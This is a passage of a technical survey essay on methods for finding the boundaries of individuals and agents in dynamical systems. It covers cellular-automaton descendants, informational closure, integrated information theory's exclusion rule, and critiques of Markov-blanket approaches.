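Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, avoids setting a penalty per variable. Doubrovinski works with cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one local rule, and tries to track an object as it moves, changes or divides. The method is to change the contents of a region and look for its descendants, which are later regions from which one could work out what the change was.

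If a small region reveals the change, so will nearly any simple larger region that contains it, and without a constraint the whole grid would count as one individual. Doubrovinski therefore accepts only regions close to the smallest size that still reveals the change. A short program must also be able to locate the region, which rules out picking cells one by one from all over the grid. Finally, the region must be connected, meaning it does not split into parts that have no direct influence on each other.

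An automaton called the parity rule shows why limiting size is not enough. Each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and otherwise 0. A square pattern under this rule travels outwards in four directions, and at certain times there are four exact copies of it. Half of the eastern copy and the opposite half of the western one together form a "chimera" that is as small as the original pattern, is easy to locate and contains all of its information. No penalty on size could exclude this chimera, so the parts must also be required to be connected.

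Looking for the smallest region that works also helps with informational closure. We can accept a closed group only if it contains no smaller closed group. In the three-unit example, this rule selects {a, b} and {c} and rejects {a, b, c}. If every bit keeps its own value, the rule selects the three single bits. In the ring example, it selects the whole ring, which is reasonable but leaves no environment. The modeller doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between bits and variables.

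Exact closure is fragile. Suppose that a copies c instead of b one time in a hundred. The environmental dependence of {a, b} rises from zero to just 0.005 bits, so {a, b} is no longer closed. The whole world is still closed, but it isn't an individual because it contains {c}, which is also closed. The only individual left is {c}, the inert bit.

To get {a, b} back, the modeller has to tolerate a little dependence and decide how much. For anything that eats or senses, the modeller would have to tolerate far more. The rule also conflicts with how Krakauer and colleagues want to count cells as individuals inside bodies, because a closed part would disqualify the whole that contains it.

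Doubrovinski also uses tolerances, for how many bits a descendant may lose and how far it may exceed the minimum size. The paper varies these values instead of defending particular ones, and treats a division into individuals as more robust the wider the range over which it persists. This is probably the best available answer to the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, since a division that holds across a wide range depends little on the exact choice. The method considers every starting region and produces a nested family of individuals instead of a single boundary. It need not favour any of them. Under the parity rule, every pattern gets copied in the same way, and Doubrovinski proves that the paper's test for preferred regions cannot distinguish the original pattern's region from any other of the same shape.

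### How many candidates are there?

Even with a perfect criterion, trying every partition is practical only for small systems. A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 2 partitions, which is manageable for the three-unit example and for small artificial brains. With 60 variables, a computer that scored a billion partitions a second would need about 36 years. For the 1,024 species in the Tangled Nature model, the number of partitions has 309 digits. There are about 1.6 quadrillion groups of exactly six species, of which Rajpal and colleagues sampled 10,000. Each score also requires an estimate of how often every combination of states occurs, and 60 on-off variables have more than a quintillion combinations.

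Growing a system one variable at a time takes far fewer trials than testing every partition. With 20 variables, it takes at most 190 trials from any one starting variable, or 3,800 from all of them, compared with 1,048,574 partitions. But as the ring shows, this kind of search can stop before adding any variable to the first.

Bourrat suggests discarding groups whose members are far apart, because neighbouring cells interact the most in simple multicellular organisms. He grants that nerve, hormonal and immune cells are exceptions. The shortcut is reasonable for a biologist who knows roughly what sort of organism to expect, but it is riskier for the visitors to the exoplanet because it assumes that individuals are compact. Krakauer and colleagues wanted a method that could recognise ant colonies, which can be spread over several places. A filter based on distance could discard a colony before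 anyone had scored it.

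## Does causal integration pick out a boundary?

Grouping a bird with a distant stone raises self-prediction only because the score adds the bird's self-prediction to the stone's. One remedy is to subtract the parts' individual self-prediction from the group's, and to count the group as a unit only if something is left over.

A simple version takes a candidate's self-prediction, cuts the candidate into two parts P and Q, and subtracts each part's own self-prediction:

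I(S';S) − I(P';P) − I(Q';Q)

The modeller tries every cut and keeps the smallest result. In the three-unit example, where a and b swap values and c keeps its own, the scores are:

| Candidate | Self-prediction (bits) | Weakest cut | Parts' self-prediction (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 2 | a from b | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| {a, c} | 1 | a from c | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 1 | b from c | 0 + 1 | 0 |
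| {a, b, c} | 3 | {a, b} from c | 2 + 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why the smallest result matters. Separating a from the other two would give {a, b, c} a score of 2, and the whole world would look like a unit. Separating c from the swapping pair loses nothing, so the score is 0. (A single bit has no parts, so this measure cannot score it.)

The measure identifies the coupled pair without needing a penalty on size. It is also less sensitive to small errors than informational closure is. If a copies c instead of b one time in a hundred, {a, b} still scores 1.95 bits, while {a, b, c} scores 0.005.

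The measure has two faults, though. First, it subtracts shared information once for each part that carries it, so the score can be negative. Suppose one coin toss sets both a and b, and each bit then keeps its value. Together they carry 1 bit about their future, but each part carries the same bit alone, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Second, the score can be positive when influence runs only one way. In the ring example (a' = b, b' = c, c' = a), the whole ring scores 2, but each pair scores 1 even though only one of its members affects the other. A modeller who accepted every positive score would therefore count the ring and its three pairs as four overlapping units made from three bits.

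### How integrated information theory draws a boundary

*Integrated information theory* (IIT) deals with both faults. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed it as a theory of consciousness, but its procedure for finding a unit's border can be considered separately. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2022) sets out the full procedure.

It begins with a table of what every state of the world leads to, which the experimenter obtains by forcing the units into each state in turn. For a candidate system, the modeller freezes all the other units in their present states and finds the next state that the candidate's present state most strongly favours. "Most strongly" means the largest value of

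p · log₂(p/q)

where p is the probability of that next state given the present one, and q is its average probability over all possible present states, weighted equally. A similar calculation finds the most strongly favoured previous state. Weighting all states equally settles the choice of starting distribution. Albantakis and colleagues argue that what a system is for itself should not depend on how often an observer happens to see it in each state.

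The modeller then cuts the candidate into parts by replacing the connections between them with random noise. If the favoured next state had probability p before the cut and p_cut after it, the loss is p · log₂(p/p_cut). The modeller also calculates the loss for the previous state and keeps the smaller of the two. The candidate's integration score, φ, is the loss at its weakest cut.

In the pair {a, b}, each bit's next value is certain. Noise on both connections makes each value equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of the right next state falls from 1 to 1/4 and the loss is 2. With noise on only one connection, the loss is 1. IIT compares cuts by their loss relative to the largest loss possible for that cut. These two cuts tie, and IIT breaks the tie in favour of the larger loss, so the pair scores 2, as it did under the simpler measure.

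Comparing relative losses is useful in larger systems. If two big clusters are joined by a few units, detaching any single unit might cause a smaller loss than separating the clusters, because it severs fewer connections. But relative to the largest loss each cut could have caused, separating the clusters causes the smaller loss.

A cut can also be made in one direction only. A weathervane doesn't affect the wind, so putting noise on the connection from the weathervane to the wind loses nothing, and the two together score 0. In the ring of three, freezing c leaves b affecting a but a not affecting b, so a and b together score 0. The other two pairs also score 0, and only the whole ring has a positive score.

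If several overlapping candidates still have positive φ, IIT applies its *exclusion* rule. The candidate with the highest φ counts as a single entity, called a *complex*, and every candidate that overlaps it is excluded. The modeller then sets aside the units in that complex and repeats the search among the rest. IIT also chooses the grain of the variables by finding the highest φ.

In Albantakis and colleagues' worked example, three noisy units, a, B and C, influence one another. φ is 0.06 for a alone, 0.17 for a and B together, and 0.13 for all three, so a and B form the complex. Adding C lowers φ here, although it could never have lowered self-prediction. One reason φ can fall is that its formula multiplies the logarithm by a probability, p. A larger system has more possible next states, so if its behaviour is uncertain, any one of them is less probable.

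In the three-unit example, the procedure picks {a, b} first and leaves c as a separate entry. The full set {a, b, c} scores 0 because nothing connects c to the others.

### From the most integrated to the only one

In the worked example, a and B score as more integrated than a, B and C, but that alone doesn't rule out the larger group as a unit. Albantakis and colleagues rule it out with their principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most". They argue that if a set counts as one entity because it has the highest φ, then for the same reason no overlapping set does.

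This follows only if a set counts as a unit because it has the *highest* φ. One could instead count any set with a positive φ as a unit, with some more tightly bound than others. The exclusion rule therefore needs another justification, which IIT takes from experience. According to Albantakis and colleagues, every experience has definite limits. A person waking up sees the whole room in front of them, but not the wall behind their head. The physical basis of the experience should then have equally definite limits.

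Even if the argument holds for consciousness, it does not carry over to agency. Overlapping agents are not obviously impossible, since a committee may act through members who are also acting for themselves. Krakauer and colleagues want to count cells as individuals inside bodies, but under the exclusion rule the cells would not count if the body formed a complex.

IIT can partly accommodate nested organisation, because the units that make up a complex can themselves be groups, as long as each group is more integrated than any of its own parts. Cells could therefore be the units of a body's complex. But Albantakis and colleagues add that such units do not exist as entities in their own right, so the theory does not allow one individual to be nested inside another.

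A modeller could still adopt exclusion as a convention. It stops b from belonging to two agents at once, which testing every candidate could not do on its own. But it gives small differences large consequences, since a candidate scoring 0.17 exists and an overlapping one scoring 0.13 does not. Ties make this worse. If overlapping candidates tie for the highest score, the procedure skips them all and takes the next best candidate that is unique. A tiny change in one connection could then break the tie and move the boundary to a completely different set of units.

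### An integrated unit that does nothing

A recent mathematical result is the clearest case against equating complexes with agents. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies a circle of on-off units. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. Mayeux proves that if the circle has at least eight units, and their number is not a multiple of three, the whole circle is a complex in every state, because its φ is always above 4 and the φ of any smaller group of its units is always below 4. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the argument.

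Mayeux's preprint presents this as the first system proved, rather than computed at small sizes, to satisfy all of IIT's requirements, including exclusion. It shows that the exclusion rule can select a large whole over all its parts. But if every unit in the circle is on, each one takes input from three units that are on. Three is odd, so every unit stays on and the circle never changes. The circle also has no sensors, actuators or environment. IIT measures how much structure a complex has with a separate quantity, Φ, and Mayeux proves that Φ exceeds 10⁴⁶ for forty units in this frozen state. Anyone who used Φ to measure agency would have to rank the circle very highly.

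IIT's developers need not accept that conclusion, because they do not treat integration as sufficient for agency. *When is an action caused from within?* suggests defining an agent as an open system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that originate within it. A complex would meet part of the first condition, but the circle fails the second because it performs no actions.

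The causal analysis by Juel and colleagues bears on the second condition. Their simulated creatures moved left or right along the bottom of a grid, catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. The researchers evolved 50 populations of 100 creatures for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sensors | Block widths to catch | Block widths to avoid | Populations reaching 80% success |
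|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

They traced the direct causes of each movement, then the causes of those causes, up to 15 steps back. They expected internal nodes to contribute more in both harder conditions. Among the direct causes, the internal share was higher than at baseline in the one-sensor condition but about the same in the hard task. The full causal chains were longer and more complicated in both harder conditions, but again only the one-sensor creatures had a higher internal share. For that condition, the comparison used mainly the 11 successful populations. A creature with one sensor has to remember what it saw a moment ago, which would explain the difference.

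The experiment shows that the origin of an action can be measured, but it did not test whether integration could be used to identify a creature's boundary, because the nodes belonging to each creature were specified in advance. Albantakis's comparison of autonomy measures comes closer to such a test, because she computed both the complexes and the internal causes of action in the same networks.

Symbols on the networks' path marked left and right turns. In one condition the symbols always meant the same thing. In the other two their meaning changed at random, so a network could do well by working it out and remembering it. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions in each condition and kept the networks that completed every path:

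| Turn symbols | Networks completing every path | Average connected internal units |
|---|---|---|
| Two, fixed meaning | 50 of 50 | 1.9 |
| Two, random meaning | 31 of 50 | 3.4 |
| Four, random meaning | 16 of 50 | 3.4 |

All of these networks also managed two paths they had not encountered during evolution, but their wiring differed. In some, the internal units influenced one another in loops, while in others, influence between units ran only from input to output, though a unit might still feed back to itself. Both kinds succeeded in all three conditions, but the second kind scored 0 for integration because no group of two or more units had influence running both ways.

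Integration and internally caused action also did not always occur together. In one successful network, internal units contributed heavily to the movements although integration was 0. In another, integration was moderate but the internal units contributed only a small share. Integration was not clearly correlated with the measures of informational closure either, which do not distinguish one unified system from several independent ones, such as {a, b} and c.

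If anything that behaves like an agent is an agent, then agents need not be integrated, because the networks that scored 0 followed the path as completely as the rest. Albantakis argues instead that autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so two systems that behave identically can differ in autonomy. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because the networks behaved alike. The visitors to the exoplanet would still have to choose between these views, and if they chose Albantakis's, they could not identify an agent just by watching it.

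### Part of the organism, or the organism and its surroundings

Even a well-integrated creature may extend beyond its complex. In Albantakis's networks, the sensors received input only from the environment, and the motors sent no output to the rest of the network. Each unit in a complex must both affect the others and be affected by them, so the complex could include at most the four internal units. If the complex is the agent, then the creature's sensors and motors are part of the agent's environment.

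IIT's developers expect the complex in a human to cover only certain regions of the brain, so this is not a problem for IIT as a theory of consciousness. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to use IIT to find the boundary of an organism.

The sensors and motors belong to a loop that runs through the world, because a creature's movements change what it senses. If the model includes the part of the world that completes the loop, the sensors and motors can join a complex, but the complex may then also include that part of the world.

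In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia modeled a sensorimotor loop with three noisy units, a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Influence runs from S to M to E and back to S. A connection of adjustable strength also runs directly from M to S, so the sensor and motor form a second loop. Two candidate systems, S with M and all three units together, had positive integration scores under an earlier version of IIT.

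When the extra connection was weak, the sensor (S), motor (M) and environment (E) together had the higher score. When it was strong, S and M alone had the higher score and barely responded to E. At a strength of about 1.1 (the other connections between units had strength 1), the higher-scoring set depended on the units' momentary state, so the boundary sometimes enclosed only S and M and sometimes included E.

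IIT's developers wanted stable borders, but Aguilera and colleagues treat the movement as a sign of agency. On their account, an agent opens and closes loops with its surroundings, and the boundary expands and contracts as it does so. They compare this to someone using a tool, who forms a single device with it while things go smoothly and comes apart from it when something interrupts the action. Their measure of agency is

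⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the score of S and M minus the score of all three units, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. If the difference is always +0.1, the measure gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it is +0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, it gives 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

Aguilera and colleagues then evolved creatures with the same three-unit structure to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. At each step, the light had a 1/32 chance of switching squares. They ran evolution separately for 36 strengths of the connections to the environment, between 0.1 and 3.5. At most strengths, the majority of the 20 best creatures scored 0 for agency, but near a strength of 1, most scored above 0. They suggest that the task was possible there but not easy, so a creature had to combine noisy signals, whereas with stronger connections it could simply react.

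The measure is above zero only if the most integrated group of units changes, so a creature whose sensor and motor always formed that group would score 0 however skilfully it acted. A change also does not show that the creature caused it, because the integration scores depend on the state of all three units, and noise in E could produce the change.

The interpretation also depends on how the units are labelled. In the light-seeking task, the "environment" unit records which square the creature is in. Someone could just as well call that the creature's position and count it as part of the creature. The boundary would then be moving within the creature, not between the creature and its environment.

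### What the search costs

Aguilera and colleagues used three units partly to keep their example minimal, but nobody can apply the full procedure to much larger systems. Mayeux puts the practical limit at roughly a dozen units. In a world of ten units, the largest candidate alone can be divided into parts in 115,974 ways, and the modeller must also decide in which direction to cut each connection. The procedure also needs the probability of every next state from every possible present state, which is readily available in a simulation but almost never in a living creature.

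Mayeux got past the limit with a proof that depended on every unit in the circle following the same simple rule. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, instead simplified the measure and applied it to infinitely large systems. In an infinite group of similar units, individual fluctuations average out, so the average activity alone describes the whole group.

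Their first agent and environment are two such groups, A and E, with average activities m_A and m_E:

m_A' = tanh(½(J_r·m_A + J_c·m_E))
m_E' = tanh(J_c·m_A)

Here J_r is the strength of the connections within the agent, and J_c is the strength of those between agent and environment. If both are weak, average activity settles at zero. It begins to settle at a nonzero value at the critical point, where J_r + J_c² = 2. As the system approaches this point from above, the integration of the agent grows without limit in proportion to J_r, and the integration of the whole grows without limit in proportion to J_c². The agent is therefore more integrated than the whole when J_r is larger than J_c², which at the critical point means J_c is below 1.

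| J_c | J_r at the critical point | J_c² | More integrated near the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.64 | Agent alone, by a factor of about 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | Agent with environment, by a factor of about 2.6 |

A second model, with separate sensor and motor groups and an environment with its own dynamics, gave a similar result. In both models, as in the three-unit one, the integrated unit includes the environment when the agent is coupled to it closely enough. These models contain only the agent and its environment, so once the two merge, nothing remains for the combined unit to act on. Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent be an active source of its interaction with an environment then cannot be applied. Tool use makes such a merger sound reasonable, but an agent combined with its tool still has an environment to act on.

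Away from critical points, total integration stays finite however many units the system has, so integration per unit falls to zero as the system grows. Aguilera and Di Paolo speculate that living things must organise themselves near critical points to stay integrated as they grow. In a longer version of the study, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), they tuned a third model so that its internal inhibition kept it near such a point in various environments. This shows that a system can regulate its own integration, but not that any organism does.

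Their measure also differs from IIT's in ways that could affect the boundary. It measures effects over an unlimited number of steps, whereas IIT measures them over one step, and it ignores causes. It also lets units outside the group being scored behave normally. Aguilera and Di Paolo found that treating those units as random noise, as IIT does at one stage of its calculation, made integration peak in the wrong place. But IIT treats units as noise only when they are outside the group and inside the candidate system. It holds units outside the candidate system fixed. Aguilera and Di Paolo skipped the second stage of the calculation, which scores the candidate as a whole, on the grounds that it would give similar results in such uniform systems.

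To find the boundary, the modellers compared the integration scores of the agent, the environment and the two together. They did not test a candidate made of half the agent and half the environment. In the first model, the environment had no internal connections, so its score had to be zero. The calculation could therefore show whether the agent or the whole was more integrated, but the modellers had already decided which units made up the agent.

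## Do Markov blankets supply a boundary?

Work on *Markov blankets* tries to get the labels "agent" and "environment" from the statistics instead of from the modeller. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, an inside and an outside, so that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

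The partition now has three groups instead of two. The usual example of the third group, the blanket, is a cell membrane, since whatever passes between the cell and its surroundings has to cross it.

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables joined by arrows. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (variables with arrows into it), its children (variables it has arrows into) and its children's other parents. The blanket has to include the other parents because, as with the matching coins, knowing the child can make one parent informative about another.

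In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) divides the blanket into *sensory* and *active* states. The outside influences the sensory states but not the active ones, and the inside influences the active states but not the sensory ones. He suggests that a cell's surface is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active. Influence can then run in a loop, from the outside through the sensory states to the inside, and back out through the active states. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call this one of the most encompassing accounts of the perception-action loop.

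The arrangement is symmetrical, however, because swapping inside with outside and sensory with active leaves the same arrows missing. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, acknowledge this symmetry in their equations. A blanket therefore can't show which side is the agent, just as Abel and colleagues' interface could not distinguish the mouse from the room.

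### Friston's particle soup

Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles to show how a blanket could form without a designer. Each particle had a position and three electrochemical states that fluctuated chaotically. Nearby particles affected one another's electrochemistry, repelled each other strongly at close range, and attracted each other weakly when their states were synchronized. A pull towards the centre held the soup together. Friston prevented a random third of the particles from influencing the electrochemistry of the others.

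He then looked for a blanket as follows:

1. After 2,048 simulated seconds, he drew up a matrix A showing which particles had influenced which at any time in the last 256 seconds.
2. He computed B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, which links each particle to its parents, its children and its children's other parents.
3. He used the principal eigenvector of B to score how strongly each particle belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and defined the eight highest scorers as the inside.
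4. He took the other particles that B linked to those eight as the blanket, and split them into sensory and active according to whether the outside influenced them.

The blanket had 38 particles, and 82 lay outside it. The eight internal particles sat close together inside the blanket, and the active particles supported the sensory ones at the surface. This arrangement somewhat resembled a cell.

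In the first of two further tests, Friston used the electrochemistry of the inside particles to predict the movements of the outside particles, then repeated the analysis with the outside movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 particles were more predictable than any in the reversed data. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but the binomial formula gives that value for six or more particles. For five or more, it gives about 0.0034. That is still small, but the formula also assumes that the particles were independent, and they were interacting.

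In the second test, Friston stopped the sensory, active or inside particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry. Each time, the cluster broke up within 512 seconds, while an undamaged one kept its shape. This shows that the cluster depended on those interactions. The test would be better evidence for a special boundary if he had done the same damage to another cluster of similar size and it had survived.

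His conclusion was much broader than the simulation. He argued that short-range forces make blankets almost inevitable, and that any system that has a blanket and whose long-run averages settle down will appear to maintain itself and to infer what lies outside it. On this view, lifelike self-organisation is almost inevitable too.

### Why blankets are cheap

Suppose each unit in a row of ten depends directly only on the states of its neighbours, like a row of magnets at a steady temperature. Units 3 and 7 form a blanket for units 4 to 6, because once you know the states of those two, knowing the rest of the row doesn't help you predict the units between them. But the row has 35 segments with a unit on each side and at least one more unit beyond those, and each of them has a blanket of this kind. Unit 3 is part of the blanket for units 4 to 6, inside the blanket for units 2 to 4, and outside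 the blanket for units 6 to 8.

If we couple units 4 to 6 so tightly that they always agree, they look much more like a single thing, but the list of 35 segments stays the same. Conditional independence here depends on which units interact, not on how strongly, so it gives no reason to prefer the tightly coupled segment to any other. Beck and Ramstead make the same point about a grid of points in space and time. Every point has a blanket purely because of how the grid is connected, and they call the definition "too expansive to be of practical use".

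Friston acknowledged in 2013 that a system can have a multitude of blankets, and that there are probably uncountably many in the universe. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, but pointed out that a petrified stone also has low entropy. He suggested that an organism may differ from a stone because it moves around among its possible states while returning to only a few of them. This may be right, but it would identify the organism by how it moves among its states rather than by its blanket.

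In the soup, too, Friston picked out the inside without using the blanket. He chose the most interconnected cluster and fixed its size at eight. With a different size, the same matrix could have given a different inside and a different blanket.

### In the model or in the world?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the search for a blanket starts from internal variables that someone has already chosen. In their example network of 20 variables, variable 9 is in the blanket if the modeller labels variable 10 as internal, but labelling variable 9 as internal instead gives a different blanket. This version of the circularity objection applies to any procedure that chooses the internal variables before finding the blanket.

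Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that the literature moves from "Pearl blankets" to "Friston blankets" without an argument, and so treats a feature of a model as a feature of the physical system. A Pearl blanket belongs to a model, and a statistician uses it to decide which variables to ignore when estimating another. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary that separates an organism from the world. In the soup, for example, they say the matrix counted only electrochemical influence, although the particles also pushed and pulled one another, and that Friston did not justify leaving those forces out.

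Defenders of Markov blankets can therefore either keep the statistical tool and give up the conclusions about where minds and organisms end, or add metaphysical premises, which then provide most of the support for those conclusions.

A defender could answer that some models are accurate, and that if the arrows in a model match real influences, the independence that follows is just as real. That seems right, so the distinction between map and territory doesn't show that blankets are fictions. But the row of ten units has 35 blanketed segments even if the model of it is perfect, so we still couldn't tell from the model which one to call the agent.

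### At one moment, or over a whole history?

The mathematical criticism concerns what a blanket has to make independent. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, argued that definitions of a blanket in different papers were not equivalent, and gave counterexamples to a central step in Friston's 2013 argument, the one that leads from having a blanket to behaving as if inferring the outside. (The *free energy principle* is the wider theory built on that argument.)

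Three small worlds show how far the definitions can differ. Each world has one bit inside, one in the middle and one outside, and the middle bit is the candidate blanket.

- *Noisy sensor*: the outside bit never changes. At each step the middle bit reads it, with a fresh one-in-ten chance of error, and the inside stores the middle's previous reading.
- *Shared recorder*: the inside and outside each keep a bit set by a separate coin toss. The middle records whether they match.
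- *Swapping bits*: this is the three-unit example, with a inside, b outside and c in the middle.

| World | Do inside and outside influence each other directly? | Bits they share, given the middle at one moment | Bits they share, given the middle's whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | No | 0.21 | 0 |
| Shared recorder | No | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping bits | Yes | 0 | 2 |

The noisy sensor is the most important case for studying agents. The inside has contact with the outside only through the sensor, but its stored reading still provides information about the outside that the sensor's latest reading does not. Anyone looking at a single moment would wrongly conclude that information bypasses the blanket, because they would not see that it came through the sensor earlier and was remembered.

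In 2022, Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley studied simple linear systems and found that the conditions the theory needs, including a blanket at a single moment, hold for only a narrow range of them. A loop through sensors and actuators does not by itself produce such a blanket.

Supporters of the theory have conceded much of this. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accepted some of Biehl and colleagues' observations but replied that none "confound" the principle. They focused on which parts of a blanketed system may be coupled through circulating flows, and on the difference between exact and approximate inference. Heins and Da Costa (2022) responded to the 2022 criticism in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, which Beck and Ramstead cite for specifying when a system's long-run statistics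 are guaranteed to contain a blanket. Beck and Ramstead agree that a system with no direct contact between inside and outside does not usually have a blanket at a single moment.

Beck and Ramstead prefer to condition on the blanket's whole history. This works for the noisy sensor, because the sensor's past readings contain everything the inside holds. But they also write that independence follows whenever inside and outside do not interact directly, and the shared recorder is a counterexample. Inside and outside still share one bit of information after conditioning on the recorder's complete history. The equations in their paper allow the same problem, because they let a blanket variable depend on both sides.

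Splitting the blanket into sensory and active states fixes this. If each blanket variable takes input from only one side, and the two sides start out independent given the blanket, then the histories of the two sides stay independent given the history of the blanket. In a row of units that update step by step from their neighbours, the blanket therefore needs two units on each side of a segment, an outer one that responds to the outside and an inner one that responds to the inside. But nearly every segment of a long row can have a blanket of this kind, so there are still far too many candidate boundaries.

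Raja and colleagues argued that the free energy principle requires a blanket and that some interesting systems lack one. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies by rejecting the second premise, citing work in which the chance of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain more variables. That work uses "soft" blankets, which are allowed to leak, and a "blanket index" that is zero only when nothing leaks. If the result holds, it answers critics who think blankets are too rare. But it would also make blankets less useful for distinguishing organisms from everything else, because almost any large system would have one.

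### Searching for blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead conclude that the theory needs an additional principle for choosing among blankets. They propose choosing the one that gives the simplest adequate description of how the whole system behaves.

Their algorithm labels every observed element at each moment as environment, an object's boundary, or an object's interior. The labels may change over time, but an element must join the boundary before it can move from interior to environment. A few summary variables describe the elements with each label, and each element's behaviour depends only on the summary variables for its current label. The interior's summary variables and the environment's can affect each other only through the boundary's.

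The program starts with a guess, revises the labels and then the summary variables, each to fit the other, and then updates the rules connecting them. It repeats these revisions and updates for 50 rounds. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each data set and kept the run with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity.

They tried it on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. The others were a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a point that moves chaotically between two lobes) and a cluster of particles that organises itself into something like a cell. These are the labels it gave for the first three:

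| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle, most common result | Moving balls | Balls in the middle of a collision | Balls nearly at rest |
| Cradle, second most common | Moving balls on one side | Balls nearly at rest | Moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | Burning zone | Front and back edges of the zone | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | Point near one lobe | Point crossing between lobes | Point near the other lobe |

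The fuse result is the most impressive, because the program found the flame without being given its location. On some runs it labelled the burnt section as the object instead, but those runs scored lower. Even in the better solution, the variable for the environment tracked the flame's position, while the variable for the interior mostly tracked the heat released.

The other results are harder to read as discoveries of objects. The cradle has two quite different divisions, and Beck and Ramstead defend both by saying that people also see it in two ways. In the second division, the choice of which side to call the object and which the environment is arbitrary. The Lorenz attractor contains only one moving point, so the labels divide its path into periods and do not separate one thing from another.

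In the cell simulation, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the program used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are stages of the same part. The program labeled the membrane as a different object when it grew whip-like arms, so anyone using the method to count individuals would have to decide which labels belong together.

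Beck and Ramstead say their approach removes the need for users to draw arbitrary boundaries. The modeller no longer has to say which elements are inside, but still has to supply the measurements, the maximum number of objects, the number of summary variables for each object and the number of different ways its elements may behave. This version also assumes that the summary variables follow linear rules and that the labels change independently of them, two assumptions that Beck and Ramstead admit make it unreliable for prediction. They also want the results to agree largely with human intuition, which reopens the regress if intuition is the only reason to trust the results.

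They consider a label good if it helps someone predict and compress observations, and they do not claim that the labelled objects have special metaphysical significance. This view is close to the modest option Bruineberg and colleagues offered, and it makes the best boundary depend partly on what data someone has and which models they are willing to consider.

A forum proposal for *unsupervised agent discovery* looks for agents more directly. It starts with unlabelled recordings and proceeds in five steps:

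1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Sort the rest into a chosen number of clusters, using the mutual information between them.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak of up to ε bits.
4. If the test fails, reduce the number of clusters and try again.
5. Label the variables in each successful cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external.

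The test data came from simple simulated machines in a shared environment. When machines shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one agent. It also merged machines that did exactly the same thing, as it would merge solar panels in different places that respond to the same sun. The program mislabeled variables that rarely changed, and the simulated machines had to be altered so that such changes were less common. It has yet to find agents in real-world data.

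Merging is a serious fault in a method for finding agents, because agents typically interact. The fourth step makes merging more likely, since every failure leads to fewer and larger clusters. A single cluster containing everything would always pass, because it has no outside to leak to. The proposal's tolerance ε could keep two interacting machines apart, but someone has to choose its value, and one that separates two machines in constant contact may also split a single machine into pieces.

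### Measuring the leaks

Andrew Critch's definition of a living system's boundary also allows leaks, but it measures them in each direction. He divides the world into viscera V (the inside), an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and an environment E. The two leaks are:

infiltration = I(V',A'; E | V,A,P)

exfiltration = I(P',E'; V | A,P,E)

Infiltration is how much the environment improves a prediction of the inside and the active boundary for someone who already knows the whole system. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. The modeller then combines the values across all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum.

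These measures improve on informational closure in one important way. If the system S consists of V, A and P, the chain rule gives

nC = infiltration + I(P'; E | V,A,P,V',A')

The last term is the environment's remaining influence on the passive boundary, which is roughly what the system perceives. Closure rules out that influence, but zero infiltration allows a system to sense things through its passive boundary. The noisy sensor passes with both leaks at zero because only the previous reading sets its inside.

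Low leakage is still easy to get. If a modeller labels an entire system as passive boundary, with no viscera and no active part, both leaks are zero whatever the system is. Critch therefore also requires the viscera and boundary to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. In his formal version, some rule must predict V' and A' from V, A and P, and must stay accurate over time. Bit c in the three-unit example also meets this condition, since the rule "keep the same value" always predicts it correctly. The formal version is therefore better at describing how something persists than at showing that it decides anything.

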